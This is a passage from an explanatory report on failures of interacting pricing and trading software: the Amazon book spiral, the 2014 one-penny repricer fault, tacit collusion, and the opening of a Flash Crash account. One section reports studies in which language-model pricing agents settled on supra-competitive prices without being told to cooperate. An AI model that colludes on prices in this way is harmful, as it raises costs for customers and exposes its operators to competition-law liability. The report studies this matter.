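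The label "AI" is more doubtful. If the sellers chose the multipliers, they made the decision that mattered, and the database's examples of human causes include the improper use of AI systems. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together. Their "other" level now covers such cases, along with unclear ones, and holds 21% of the risks they coded. In the database, it holds 8 of 988 incidents, or 0.8%. Part of the difference must be that a published list can leave the cause of a risk vague, while an incident involves particular people and programs. But the database's definition of "other" also doesn't mention interaction. A loop between two programs would be hard to classify even under the newer wording, which mentions only interaction between humans and AI.

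The first half of "lack of capability or robustness" does not apply, because the programs applied their multipliers to within about one part in a million for over a week. Lack of robustness fits better, because the definition covers systems that do not perform effectively "under varying conditions", and profnath's rule was ruinous against one rival though it made sense against others. But a reader who saw the label would probably look for a defective program. No other subdomain in the database is closer, because none covers failures among several systems. Slattery and colleagues do count multi-agent risks separately, and found them in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed.

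### What 958 out of 988 means

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives totals for every incident that the software has classified:

| Axis | Most common level | Second | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Post-deployment: 958 | Pre-deployment: 22 | 8 |
| Entity | AI: 699 | Human: 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 | Intentional: 416 | 12 |

The 988 records that the software had classified were roughly two-thirds of the database, which held 1,505 records on 17 June 2026, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own taxonomy leaves out failures that occur entirely among agents.

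Almost 97% of the classified incidents are post-deployment, so the timing axis does little to separate them. Two incidents drawn at random would differ in intent about half the time and in entity about 42% of the time, but in timing only about 6% of the time. Classifying the book as a post-deployment failure therefore adds very little to knowing that it is in the database.

The imbalance comes from how incidents reach the database. People report harm, and a system seldom harms the public before it is deployed. Faults caught in testing do not make the news, so they are missing from the totals. The totals are therefore not evidence that most faults arise after deployment, or that testing beforehand matters less than monitoring afterwards, and the opposite may even be true.

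The database takes its timing axis from Yampolskiy but changes the question. He asked when a system acquired its dangerous property, while the database records when the risk "is presented as occurring". Because he never defined deployment, the database counts a system as deployed once end users, and not just developers, are using it. It still gives vulnerabilities from coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment risk. A coding error that hurts somebody years later could be classified as pre- or post-deployment, but a news report about it will mostly describe the injury, which favors post-deployment.

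An axis like this also makes automatic classification seem more accurate than it is. Software that always answered "post-deployment" would match 97% of these labels. Always giving the most common answer for intent would match only 57%, so a check of the software's accuracy should focus on intent.

The timing axis is useful only for picking out exceptions. The 22 pre-deployment incidents might be accidents during trials or mistakes by the classifier, and a person could read them all in an afternoon.

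The book's subdomain, 7.3, has a similar problem. It contains 253 incidents, which is a quarter of all those classified and more than any other subdomain has. Its whole domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", contains 261.

Pooling several databases would not necessarily help. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined three collections of incident reports in *When AI Fails, What Works?* and noted that the collections define harm, risk, incident and error differently.

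### Inferring causes from similar cases

In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) try to classify incidents by their technical causes, which outsiders seldom know. Airlines must report incidents, with findings, but no equivalent rule existed for AI when the paper was written, so Pittaras and McGregor had to infer causes from public reports. Their annotators first identify the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the reports. They then look up earlier incidents in which a system had the same goal, and use these and their own expertise to infer how the system probably worked. Finally, they infer the likely technical causes of the failure. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the supporting passages and their reasoning.

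In a first trial, the annotators covered 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, and found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. Just over half of all their labels were only "potential".

Record 528 has no such annotation, but the method suits the book well. The goal was to set a price in relation to a competitor's. The programs did this by multiplying by a fixed number, which counts as "known" even though nobody outside saw the programs. Three causes also count as "known": the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, each program took the other's output as its input, and neither had a maximum below the prices it reached. The programs may also have had no way to alert their owners, or may have sent alerts that nobody read, but this fourth cause is only "potential".

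Allowing several causes is better than allowing only one. The annotators can also add a new tag when no existing one fits, so they could create one for feedback between systems. In record 528, the confidence label "potential" next to Amazon's name would have warned readers not to rely on it.

The second step, looking up systems with the same goal, is the weak one. It would lead from the book to other pricing software, whose failures may have been quite different, but not to programs that trade shares, though these can also react to one another's prices. The database's own search for related cases, which compares the wording of reports, does worse. For the book it suggests an incident in which Amazon censored gay books, another about bias in Amazon's hiring software, and a third about software that rated text involving women and minorities as toxic. None of these has much in common with the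 spiral, though the first two also involve Amazon.

Pittaras and McGregor also cover only technical causes, though they planned to add others. For now, their scheme would have no label for the fact that neither bookseller was checking its prices.

### Failures that take two systems

Two schemes deal specifically with several systems acting at once, and both mention the book. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that does well in some situations damages its own results because of what other agents do. An agent is anything that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings, and need not be intelligent or malicious. Profnath's program easily fits this definition, since its rule did harm only because bordeebook's program reacted to it.

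Manheim describes five classes of failure. In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In a coordination failure, agents clash although their goals are compatible. In the other three, an opponent exploits the victim's blind spots, feeds it false or selected information, or takes control of the computer it runs on or depends on.

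He puts the book under accidental steering, as an illustration of what he calls a catastrophic threshold failure. In his model, each agent i controls one quantity, xᵢ, and tries to make it large. What the agent really wants, Gᵢ, depends on the total:

Gᵢ = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T, and Gᵢ = a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T.

Here a is a constant and T is the threshold. Suppose a is 0, T is 10 and there are two agents. If each sets its quantity at 4, the total is 8 and each is better off by 8. If each then raises its quantity to 6, the total passes the threshold and each ends up at −12. Each agent sees only its own quantity, and 6 looks better than 4.

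The book has such a threshold, the price above which nobody will buy. A higher price benefits whoever makes the sale until it passes that threshold, when it becomes worthless to both sellers. The threshold explains why the outcome was bad but not why prices kept rising, since they grew by the same 27% a round on either side of it. Prices kept rising because each program read the other's price and set its own in response, though neither seller could see the other's pricing rule. In Manheim's model, the agents act independently and cannot see each other's quantities. The failure therefore belongs in Manheim's class, but the model behind that class lacks the feedback between the two prices.

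The same programs could fall into a different class if someone deliberately tricked them. Manheim cites two commenters on Eisen's blog who suggested that people could exploit badly built pricing rules to get discounts. Someone could list a copy at $10 without intending to sell it. If profnath's program followed that price, it would drop its own to $9.98, and the trickster could buy profnath's real copy. Manheim would call this input spoofing, even though the program and its missing limit would be the same and only the other party's intentions would have changed.

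Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, separate the kind of failure from the conditions that bring it about. They have three kinds, which depend on what the agents want and on whether people want them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict: agents whose goals partly differ reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other.
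- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

The book appears as an "amusing and fortunately harmless example" in a footnote to the discussion of collusion in markets. Prices did rise far above any competitive level, as they do when sellers collude. But collusion means cooperation at somebody else's expense, and these sellers gained nothing because there was no customer to exploit at $23 million.

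Miscoordination fits no better, because it requires agents to want exactly the same outcome, and each bookseller wanted the sale for itself. The definition of conflict nearly fits. With both prices back near $100, profnath would have had some chance of a sale and bordeebook would have been no worse off, so the outcome at $23 million was wasteful in the way the definition requires. But Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for failures to cooperate where cooperation is desirable, and cooperation on prices between rival booksellers is undesirable. The spiral was a failure of competition in which nobody cooperated, and none of the three kinds covers that.

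The paper's conditions, which it calls risk factors, fit the book better. One of the seven is "destabilising dynamics", which includes feedback loops. A second footnote, in the discussion of feedback loops, refers back to the book as a simpler example than the Flash Crash. The paper also allows for agents whose actions vary while their strategies stay fixed, which exactly describes the two fixed multipliers. Another risk factor, information asymmetry, applies because each seller knew a rule that the other did not.

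Hammond and colleagues also list the Flash Crash under two risk factors and none of the three kinds of failure. They explain that some failures come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than the competent pursuit of their objectives, and they discuss these under the risk factors. The useful part of the scheme for the book is therefore the list of mechanisms. Someone who knows that two programs were in a feedback loop knows to check the product of their multipliers.

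### Four descriptors for the later cases

None of the schemes above covers both the interaction and the people, so this report compares the cases in the following sections using the four descriptors below. These were made for this comparison and are not a published scheme. They draw on all of the schemes above and allow more than one answer where a case needs it.

| Descriptor | Possible answers | *The Making of a Fly* |
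|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lay | One component; the interaction; the deployment; the goal and authority given | The interaction |
| Degree of human agency | Nobody could reasonably have foreseen it; somebody could have; somebody expected it and went ahead; somebody aimed for it | Somebody could have foreseen it |
| When introduced and when shown | Two dates, or the best available estimates | Introduced when each program was following the other, date unknown; shown by 8 April 2011 |
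| How preventable | Trivially, with some difficulty, with great difficulty or not at all, and by whom | Trivially, by either seller |

The bookshop manager with 10,000 titles illustrates the first descriptor. If her repricer drops a decimal point, the fault lies in one component. If she applies the rule for paperbacks to her rare books, the program works and the fault lies in how she deployed it. If she tells the program to make as much as possible on each sale, and it sets prices so high that hardly anything sells, she gave it the wrong goal. If she lets it order stock when it only needed to set prices, she gave it too much authority. An interaction failure happens even though every component does what its owner told it to do.

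The book is harder to classify than the table suggests because neither program had a maximum price. The two pricing rules together raised the price, and the missing maximum let it keep rising. The omission was an error in each program, so a strict engineer might also list it under "one component". But missing safeguards belong under the fourth descriptor, because cases are easier to compare when what caused a failure is kept separate from what might have stopped it.

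In the second descriptor, "expected" falls between "could have foreseen" and "aimed for". Existing schemes do not separate this level clearly. Slattery and colleagues would count an expected side effect as intentional, while Scott and Yampolskiy reserve that word for failures that somebody caused deliberately. An official who runs a program knowing that it will wrongly reject some applicants is not careless in the way bordeebook was, but is not trying to reject them either. An outcome that somebody aimed for is not an unintended failure, but an attacker's aim may still be one cause among several.

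Recording two dates avoids the problem with the timing axis. For the book, the gap between them may have been about six weeks, if prices started at $134.97 and rose once a day. A long gap means that the fault could go unnoticed in a working system, perhaps because it did no harm until something else changed. A short gap suggests a fault that a trial run might have revealed.

Preventability is the hardest of the four to judge fairly because of hindsight. A judgment should rest on what people knew and which tools they had before the failure. Rosenman called leaving out a price ceiling a basic mistake, but he said so after the spiral, and he was selling pricing software. What the sellers knew at the time is better evidence. Even without knowing about each other's rules, they could have decided that no copy of a book first sold for $32.95 should ever cost a million dollars.

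## Other results of competing price software: one-penny sales and prices that settle too high

Each seller in the Amazon spiral used only one multiplier. Repricing software now offers sellers many more settings, and some combinations lead to unwanted prices very different from the spiral's $23 million. A price can drop to the lowest figure the software accepts, or settle at a level that looks normal but is higher than competition would allow.

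### How a commercial repricer works

Repricers are cheap and easy to find. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) counted 185 of them, sold by 130 companies, in an October 2021 search. Among those with published prices in euros, the median cost for a small shop was €197 a month. Amazon gives its sellers a simple repricer for free. The companies advertised just over half of the products as using AI, but only 50 as self-learning, meaning that they work out their own strategy from experience. Calzolari and Hanspach could not check these claims, and software companies have more reason to exaggerate their use of AI than to understate it.

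Sellers on Amazon compete largely for the Buy Box, the panel on a product's page that customers click to start a purchase. It shows only one seller's offer at a time. Repricing companies tell sellers that 80% to 90% of Amazon's sales go through it. Amazon does not publish how it chooses the seller, but a low price and good reviews matter a lot.

A seller using a typical repricer therefore sets two rules, one for when the seller holds the Buy Box and one for when another seller does. The dashboard that Hillenbrand and colleagues built for their experiment, modelled on one from the repricing company BQool, offers the same four choices for each rule. The program can keep the current price, set a fixed one, move the seller's price up or down, or set a price relative to the rival's. A seller might undercut the rival by a dollar after losing the box, and add a dollar while holding it. The seller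 also chooses a starting price and decides what the program does when the price reaches its upper or lower limit.

Some companies sell a pricing rule that undercuts rivals until it reaches the minimum price, then jumps back to a high one. One of them calls this "oscillation". The seller gives up the Buy Box for a while, hoping that rivals' programs will follow the price up.

Calzolari and Hanspach reproduce a rule from a repricer called Prisync that, like bordeebook's, sets a price above the cheapest competitor's. It adds €5, provided that this leaves a margin of at least €5. Suppose that the only competitor always undercuts this seller by 1%. If the first seller's price is A, each round changes it to 0.99 × A + 5, and it stops changing when A = 0.99 × A + 5, which happens at €500. The competitor then charges €495. The two would reach these prices from any starting point, but getting halfway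 from €30 to €500 would take 69 rounds. If the competitor undercut by only 0.17%, as profnath did, the first seller's price would settle at about €2,900.

Replacing one percentage with a fixed sum is enough to stabilize a runaway price, though the stable price may still be absurd. An alarm for sudden jumps would not help much, because the daily rises get smaller as the price approaches its stable level.

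### The one-penny sales of December 2014

RepricerExpress, a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, advertised its repricing software as "risk free and safe in every way", according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). At about 7 pm on Friday 12 December 2014, the software began sending Amazon's UK site wrong prices for goods listed by the sellers who used it. The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas* reported that mattresses, headphones and batteries went on sale for a penny. Shoppers told one another about the prices on Twitter.

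RepricerExpress took an hour to stop sending wrong prices, and most accounts give that as the length of the fault, but the prices it had already sent stayed on Amazon for longer. According to the company's emails to clients, which Channel 4 News collected, the company was still restoring the original prices at 11:08 pm and did not describe the work as largely complete until early on Saturday.

RepricerExpress does not appear to have published a cause. Its chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said in a statement printed by ChannelX (2014) that a problem had "caused incorrect pricing to be sent to Amazon" and that the company was still investigating. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) blamed a "self-reinforcing loop" but gave no source. Such a loop would have pushed prices down the way the book's spiral pushed its price up.

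The size of the price cuts required is evidence against a loop. Some repricing companies say that Amazon limits outside software to 30 price changes an hour. If the same limit applied in 2014, two programs would have had to undercut each other by about 11% every time to bring a £12.99 game down to a penny within the hour, far more than a seller needs to win a sale. A loop would also have required a rival with a similar program for each item. A fault inside RepricerExpress could have cut the prices of thousands of unrelated goods at once, without involving anyone else's software.

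Some items sold for more than a penny. The video-game seller Go2Games had shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers paid £146.59. At a penny each, that sum would have bought 14,659 games worth an average of 75p, which is implausibly little for a video game. A customer of another seller bought 95 board games for 99p each instead of £12.99. Channel 4 News wrote that the goods were on sale "at minimum prices", so the software may have sent Amazon each item's lower limit instead of its price. This is a guess, but it would explain why the wrong prices differed.

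The size of the incident is also uncertain. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* reported about 2,000 affected sellers, which would mean an average of up to 37,500 items each. The 75 million figure came from Feedvisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress. The Guardian reported that thousands of items and scores of small family businesses were affected.

### Who paid for the penny sales

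A seller loses no money on a wrong price until somebody ships the goods. Many of the sellers used Fulfilment by Amazon, a service in which Amazon stores, packs and sends a seller's stock for a fee. Its warehouses processed penny orders like any others. A seller who commented on ChannelX's report said that his own packers check that each order has the right price, and that a fulfilment company couldn't do that. Two automated systems therefore contributed to the losses, but only the pricing software was faulty.

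Amazon cancelled what it called the vast majority of the orders and did not charge sellers for those. It told sellers whose goods had already gone out to ask the software company, RepricerExpress, about compensation. Doherty told EcommerceBytes that the company did not have immediate answers (*Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*). Unless RepricerExpress paid later, the sellers bore the loss. Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, had more than £30,000 worth of orders marked as dispatched. Judith Blackford, who ran a fancy-dress business, expected to lose between £15,000 and £20,000. Another seller told City AM that Amazon had charged him about £4,800 in fees after customers took 12,000 of his products.

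Cancelled orders had a price too. Disappointed customers left one-star reviews, and some sellers lost the Buy Box because of them.

None of these sellers was watching their prices on a Friday evening, and by the time they knew what was wrong, they had lost much of their power to stop it. A competitor telephoned Le Corre to ask if he realised that everything he sold was on sale for a penny. He took his shop offline at once, but by the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders. Blackford noticed the surge in orders herself, but Amazon's support line was closed until morning. Stephen Palmer, who sold televisions and phones, rang Amazon to stop an order for 59 phones, but a day later its warehouse marked the order as dispatched.

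Amazon already had rules for catching suspicious prices, but it let sellers opt out of all of them. EcommerceBytes reported that Amazon had announced the end of this blanket opt-out only a week before the fault. From 14 January 2015, sellers had to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would deactivate listings whose prices its default rules flagged as likely errors. In 2012, a fault at another repricing service had reportedly caused penny listings for about 100 sellers.

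A minimum price stored by Amazon is safer than one stored by the repricer, because a fault in the repricer cannot remove it. But one commenter on ChannelX thought that adding minimums to thousands of existing listings would take weeks unless a seller could upload them all together.

A later fault at another company is much better documented. Pingoru's *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018) reproduces the account that Informed Repricer gave its users. On 3 April 2018, its engineers made a small change to stop database delays. With certain settings, the change left the seller's identity blank when the program looked up who held the Buy Box. The program could no longer detect that its own user already had the box, so it kept cutting the price to win it. This must have looked like a price war to the user, and it stopped only when the price reached the minimum the user had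 set.

The first complaint arrived on 5 April. The engineers released two patches that day, both aimed at the wrong cause, and the second appeared to work. More complaints came in over the weekend. The engineers found the real cause on 9 April and had corrected every price by the next evening. About 200 users were affected, and during those six days only their minimum prices protected them. The company then added an automated test for this exact situation, and a final check that discards a new price if the marketplace's data about the offer don't match the company's own. It also considered letting support staff pause price changes during an investigation.

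### How a price can stay high without an agreement

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Software makes this easier because it can respond quickly to every price cut.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and in each period one customer buys one item from whoever is cheaper, with a coin toss settling ties. If both sellers charge 10, each earns an average of 5 a period. If one cuts its price to 9, it earns 9 in that period. But if the other's program matches the cut in the next period, both charge 9 from then on and earn an average of 4.5 each. The first seller gains 4 once and then loses 0.5 in every later period, so the gain is gone after eight periods. A seller who knows that the rival's program always matches has no reason to cut its price.

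If both programs undercut by 1 instead, the price falls from 10 to a minimum of 2 in eight moves, and each seller earns 1 a period. Customers benefit from the lower price. The sellers in each pair never communicate with each other, and the pairs differ only in what each program does after losing a sale.

Hillenbrand and colleagues used this market in their experiment. Each game had 50 periods, the sellers took turns changing their prices, and prices could be any whole number from 2 to 10. Participants set their rules before the game began and could not change them until it ended. A rule could not treat the last period differently, so nobody could plan a final price cut that the other seller had no chance to answer. The dashboard allowed 67,068 distinct strategies. Hillenbrand and colleagues computed the outcome of every pair and found that any price from 2 to 10 could be stable, meaning that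 neither seller would gain by changing strategy alone.

They recruited people online in December 2025 and analysed 966 of them, in 483 pairs. Each pair played five games and could revise their rules between games. The pairs saw one of six versions of the dashboard:

| Version of the dashboard | Average price | Share of rules that match the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.43 | 8.1% |
| Plain, with a neutral chatbot | 3.52 | 6.5% |
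| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 12.4% |
| Warning, with a chatbot instructed to favour cooperation | 4.15 | 6.5% |
| Warning, with three ready-made rules | 4.26 | 23.3% |
| Warning, with a one-click matching rule and advice to start at 10 | 5.28 | 40.0% |

Prices were above the competitive level of 2 even with the plain dashboard. A short text warning against price wars raised them by a fifth, and the one-click rule raised them by more than half. The chatbots, which ran on the language model Llama 3.3, made no significant difference, although most participants who had one used it. The menu of three rules did not raise prices significantly above their level with the warning alone, perhaps because one of the three was a rule for undercutting.

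The dashboards worked largely by getting people to set higher starting prices. Once Hillenbrand and colleagues accounted for the starting price, none of the differences between the versions was significant. A high starting price lasted only if neither program undercut the other, so the starting price and the pricing rule reinforced each other.

Repricing companies warn their customers about price wars and have a financial reason to, since profitable sellers keep paying for their subscriptions. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale also earns more when prices are high.

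### From Amazon sellers to language models

Real sellers have learned some of the same tactics. The economist Leon Musolff studied outside sellers' pricing on Amazon and concluded that letting simple programs set prices can help tacit collusion, because it limits the strategies available to each seller. Some sellers' programs used the "oscillation" rule, raising prices at regular times, typically at night, to get competing programs to raise theirs. During the day the programs undercut one another again, so prices moved in cycles.

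Self-learning programs don't need to be given a rule like this. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published a simulation in which two programs set prices by trial and error. Each began with no knowledge of the market and kept whatever had earned it the most. Their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded with a cut of its own, and over the following periods both prices rose back to about where they had been. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which makes this collusion rather than slow learning.

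The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues could not see which stations used pricing software, so they looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes. In the 2020 version of their paper, margins in local markets with only two stations rose by 28% if both adopted the software, but did not change if only one did. The rise took about a year to appear, which suggests that the programs had to learn. However, adoption was inferred, and stations that adopted together may have had something else in common.

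Pricing software built on language models now needs almost no time to learn to keep prices high. Sara Fish and colleagues had copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other, with instructions that told them to seek long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating. Prices settled above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above it they settled.

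Hillenbrand and colleagues gave language models the same plain dashboard that people had used and told them to maximise their own average profit. Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than people did. GLM-5, released in February 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, produced the highest prices of any person or model in the study when its reasoning mode was on, which let it work through the problem at length before answering. Most of the models chose to start with a high price and then match their rival's. A seller who asked one of them for a profitable rule might never learn that the profit depended on the other seller's program doing the same.

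### Objections and replies

Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle down. With one price change every 20 minutes, that would take about 32 years, and no shop would accept bad prices for that long while its software learned. The usual reply is that the programs can learn before a shop uses them, and Calzolari and Hanspach note that companies often train them in simulated markets. This answers only part of the objection, because a program trained against one simulated rival may not cope with a different real one. The objection does not apply to fixed rules and language models, because neither has to learn while setting prices.

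Another doubt is that many simulations pit a program against a copy of itself, while real sellers buy from different companies. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested this by replaying the participants' first rules against opponents who had used the plain dashboard. Users of the one-click version still raised the price, but only by 0.63, about a third of the original effect. Among the language models, pairs drawn from all the models and settings averaged 3.55, no different from people with the plain dashboard. Pairs in which both models had reasoning switched on averaged 5.20, though there were only 15 such pairs. High prices evidently depend a good deal, but not completely, on sellers using similar software.

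High prices may not require both sellers to have fast software. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), by the economists Brown and MacKay, describes a model in which some firms can change prices more often than others. In that model, simple programs that react to rivals raise prices even though every firm is competing. A slower seller has less to gain from cutting its price when it knows a faster one will respond at once.

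The experiments are also simpler than real markets. Hillenbrand's market has only two sellers, and a customer always buys at any price up to 10. Real customers can go without or buy elsewhere, and a third seller can enter. The participants were not professional sellers, though the small traders who use these dashboards mostly aren't professional economists. The petrol stations are the best answer to this objection because their customers were real, but high prices are unusually easy to sustain for petrol because every station sells nearly the same thing, prices are public, and few new stations open. It would be harder to keep prices high for toys on Amazon.

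### Whether the book was tacit collusion

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, gave a speech on algorithms in Berlin on 16 March 2017. Later accounts say she cited *The Making of a Fly* as an early example of tacit collusion, but reports from the time focus on other points. *EU's Vestager warns companies against abusing algorithms* (Foo, 2017) reported a threat of heavier fines for companies that use software to form cartels or block rivals. Out-Law News' *Concern over collusion through algorithms raised by EU competition regulator* focused on deliberate price-fixing and a warning that a company may be found to collude because of how its software operates.

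The label doesn't fit the book, because neither bookseller is known to have gained from the spiral. One of them could perhaps have gained briefly. If the spiral started at $134.97, both prices were below $1,000 for about the first eight days, and a desperate laboratory might have paid $200 or $300. But used copies were on sale from $35.54. Sellers who collude have to stop raising the price while somebody will still pay it, and here the price soon rose beyond what even desperate customers would pay.

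The book's price rise also lacked the mechanism of tacit collusion, in which a seller keeps its price up because a cut would provoke its rival into taking the sale back. Bordeebook's program followed profnath's price down on 19 April, but it stopped 27% above it, as always. Profnath could have cut its price on any day and remained the cheaper of the two, and the only obstacle was that nobody there was checking the price.

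### When a high price stops being unintended

The same high price can be intended by one seller and unintended by another, because intent depends on what each was aiming for. A seller who chooses a matching rule because it seems fair, and later finds that prices have drifted up, did not aim for high prices. If she then leaves the rule running, she expects high prices and accepts them. A seller who chooses the one-click rule after reading that both sellers will earn more if both use it is aiming for the high price.

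The repricing company's intention may differ from the seller's. If the company puts a button under a warning against price wars, it presumably wants sellers to press it. Even if thousands of sellers do so without reading the explanation, the company still intended the high prices that result, though it didn't set them itself.

A seller's intent is harder to judge when she tells a language model to maximise profit without saying how. If the high price counted as an accident, anyone could avoid responsibility by giving vaguer instructions. Calzolari and Hanspach cite a related argument by the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke that even an unsophisticated program makes collusion easier because it gives people some mental distance from the wrongdoing.

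Under US and EU competition law, an ordinary seller may charge what it likes and may watch and respond to its rivals, but it may not agree on prices with them. EU law also forbids "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Using software to carry out an agreement is no defence. The US Department of Justice prosecuted David Topkins, who had agreed prices for posters with other Amazon sellers and used software to apply them. The UK's competition authority decided a similar case about posters and frames in 2016.

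An EU case of the same year, Eturas, was less clear-cut. The operator of a Lithuanian online booking system capped the discounts that travel agents could offer at 3% and informed them through the system. The agents had not discussed the cap with one another. The EU's Court of Justice held that they could be presumed to have colluded, but only if they knew of the message and did not distance themselves from it, for example by objecting.

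Vestager warned in 2017 that companies "can't escape responsibility for collusion by hiding behind a computer program", as quoted in RBB's *Automatic Harm to Competition* (2018). The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors likewise treat a pricing program like an employee working under the firm's control, so the firm is liable for what the program does. But high prices are not always the result of collusion, because two sellers' programs can independently learn to match each other without the sellers agreeing to anything.

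Recent American laws focus on shared software. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The term covers any algorithm that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. The law also forbids coercing others into following such an algorithm's prices, and makes it easier to bring a case without first ruling out that the sellers acted independently. New York's law on rents, in force since December 2025, applies to anyone who helps landlords coordinate through software "knowingly or with reckless disregard". Recklessness covers a person who saw the risk and went ahead. Most of the older cases did not need to consider it because the people involved had plainly made a deal.

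An opinion piece in The Sling on Amazon's Buy Box argues that looking only for shared algorithms misses the danger that different repricers will behave alike. Musolff's evidence supports this, since programs that undercut and reset can push one another's prices up regardless of who wrote them. Hillenbrand's replayed games support it only in part, because much of the effect disappeared when the sellers had used different dashboards.

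Proof is also difficult. *EU antitrust enforcement 2.0* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017) reports that the Commission opened a new channel for anonymous tips about cartels on the day of Vestager's speech. Tips can expose a price-fixing deal because somebody in the company usually knows about it, but an employee has nothing to report if the shop's program has learned to match its rival without anyone noticing.

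### The penny sales and the high prices compared

The four descriptors separate these cases more clearly than the single label "pricing failure" would:

| Descriptor | RepricerExpress, December 2014 | Prices that settle too high |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lay | Probably one component, the repricer | The interaction, sometimes also the goal given |
| Degree of human agency | Somebody could have foreseen it | Anything from "could have foreseen it" to "aimed for it" |
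| When introduced and when shown | Introduced at an unknown date; shown at about 7 pm on 12 December 2014 | Introduced when the sellers' rules begin to support each other; perhaps never shown |
| How preventable | Trivially, by a minimum price enforced outside the repricer | With difficulty, mostly by repricing companies and marketplaces |

RepricerExpress had some reason to foresee the fault, given the penny listings of 2012 and Amazon's announcement the week before. The sellers had less reason, though those who had opted out of Amazon's checks had given up an existing protection.

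High prices are harder to prevent because the seller, who could do so most easily, profits from them. A maximum price does not help if prices settle below it. The company that designs the dashboard could remove the one-click rule or the advice to start high. Hillenbrand's results suggest that this would lower prices, but it would go against the interests of the company's own customers, the sellers.

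The penny prices were noticed within the hour because shoppers were rapidly buying up the sellers' stock. In the German petrol markets, customers kept buying fuel as usual, and economists needed years of price data to find that anything had changed.

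## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010: trading programs reacting to one another

The damage that trading programs did to American share prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 was obvious within minutes, unlike the high petrol prices. Slides from the SEC (2010), the US stock market regulator, show the Dow Jones index 3.91% below its previous close at 2:40 pm New York time and 9.16% below it between 2:45 and 2:47. By about 3 pm most shares were back at normal prices. The Dow finished the day 348 points down after falling nearly 1,000, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). People now call the episode the Flash Crash.

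The official account, CFTC and SEC (2010), is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. The commissions themselves took no position on its findings.

### Futures and the firms that trade them

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. When an E-mini expires, one side pays the other $50 for each point the index has moved, rather than delivering shares.

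Investors use the E-mini to protect themselves against a falling market, which is called hedging. Suppose a fund owns $55,000 of shares that move with the index, and sells one E-mini when the index is at 1,100. If the index drops 10%, the fund loses $5,500 on the shares but gains 110 points at $50 each on the contract, which is also $5,500.

A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell the same security throughout the day and earns the small difference between its two prices. High-frequency traders often do similar work with very fast programs, buying and reselling within moments and rarely holding much. In the E-mini market, neither kind of firm was required to keep trading when conditions got worse.

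### The order to sell 75,000 contracts

Investors were already nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 pm, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion early that morning. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The CFTC and SEC do not name the seller, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Barclays Capital had supplied the selling program, and Waddell & Reed chose the settings.

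The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Less than a year earlier, the same company had made a sale at least as large, using both manual trading and programs that took price, time and volume into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole order on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

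Officials could only speculate that the company chose the faster method because it was late in the day. The stock market was due to close at 4 pm, which left too little time for a five-hour sale. But ignoring the price also put the company itself at risk, because each one-point fall in the index reduced the value of every unsold contract by $50, or $3.75 million across the whole order.

### How the volume rule fed on itself

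The 9% rule was a proxy for a sensible goal, selling only as fast as the market could absorb. Heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy, but it can also mean that the same few traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. The program had no way to distinguish the two cases.

Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, whatever the program does. In the first minute the program sells 900. If long-term investors buy them and keep them, the total volume is 10,900, and the program sells 981 in the next minute. But if a high-frequency trader buys them and resells them, each resale adds to the volume. The program's sales then depend on how many times each contract changes hands within the minute, counting the program's own sale:

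| Minute | Once | Six times | Twelve times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
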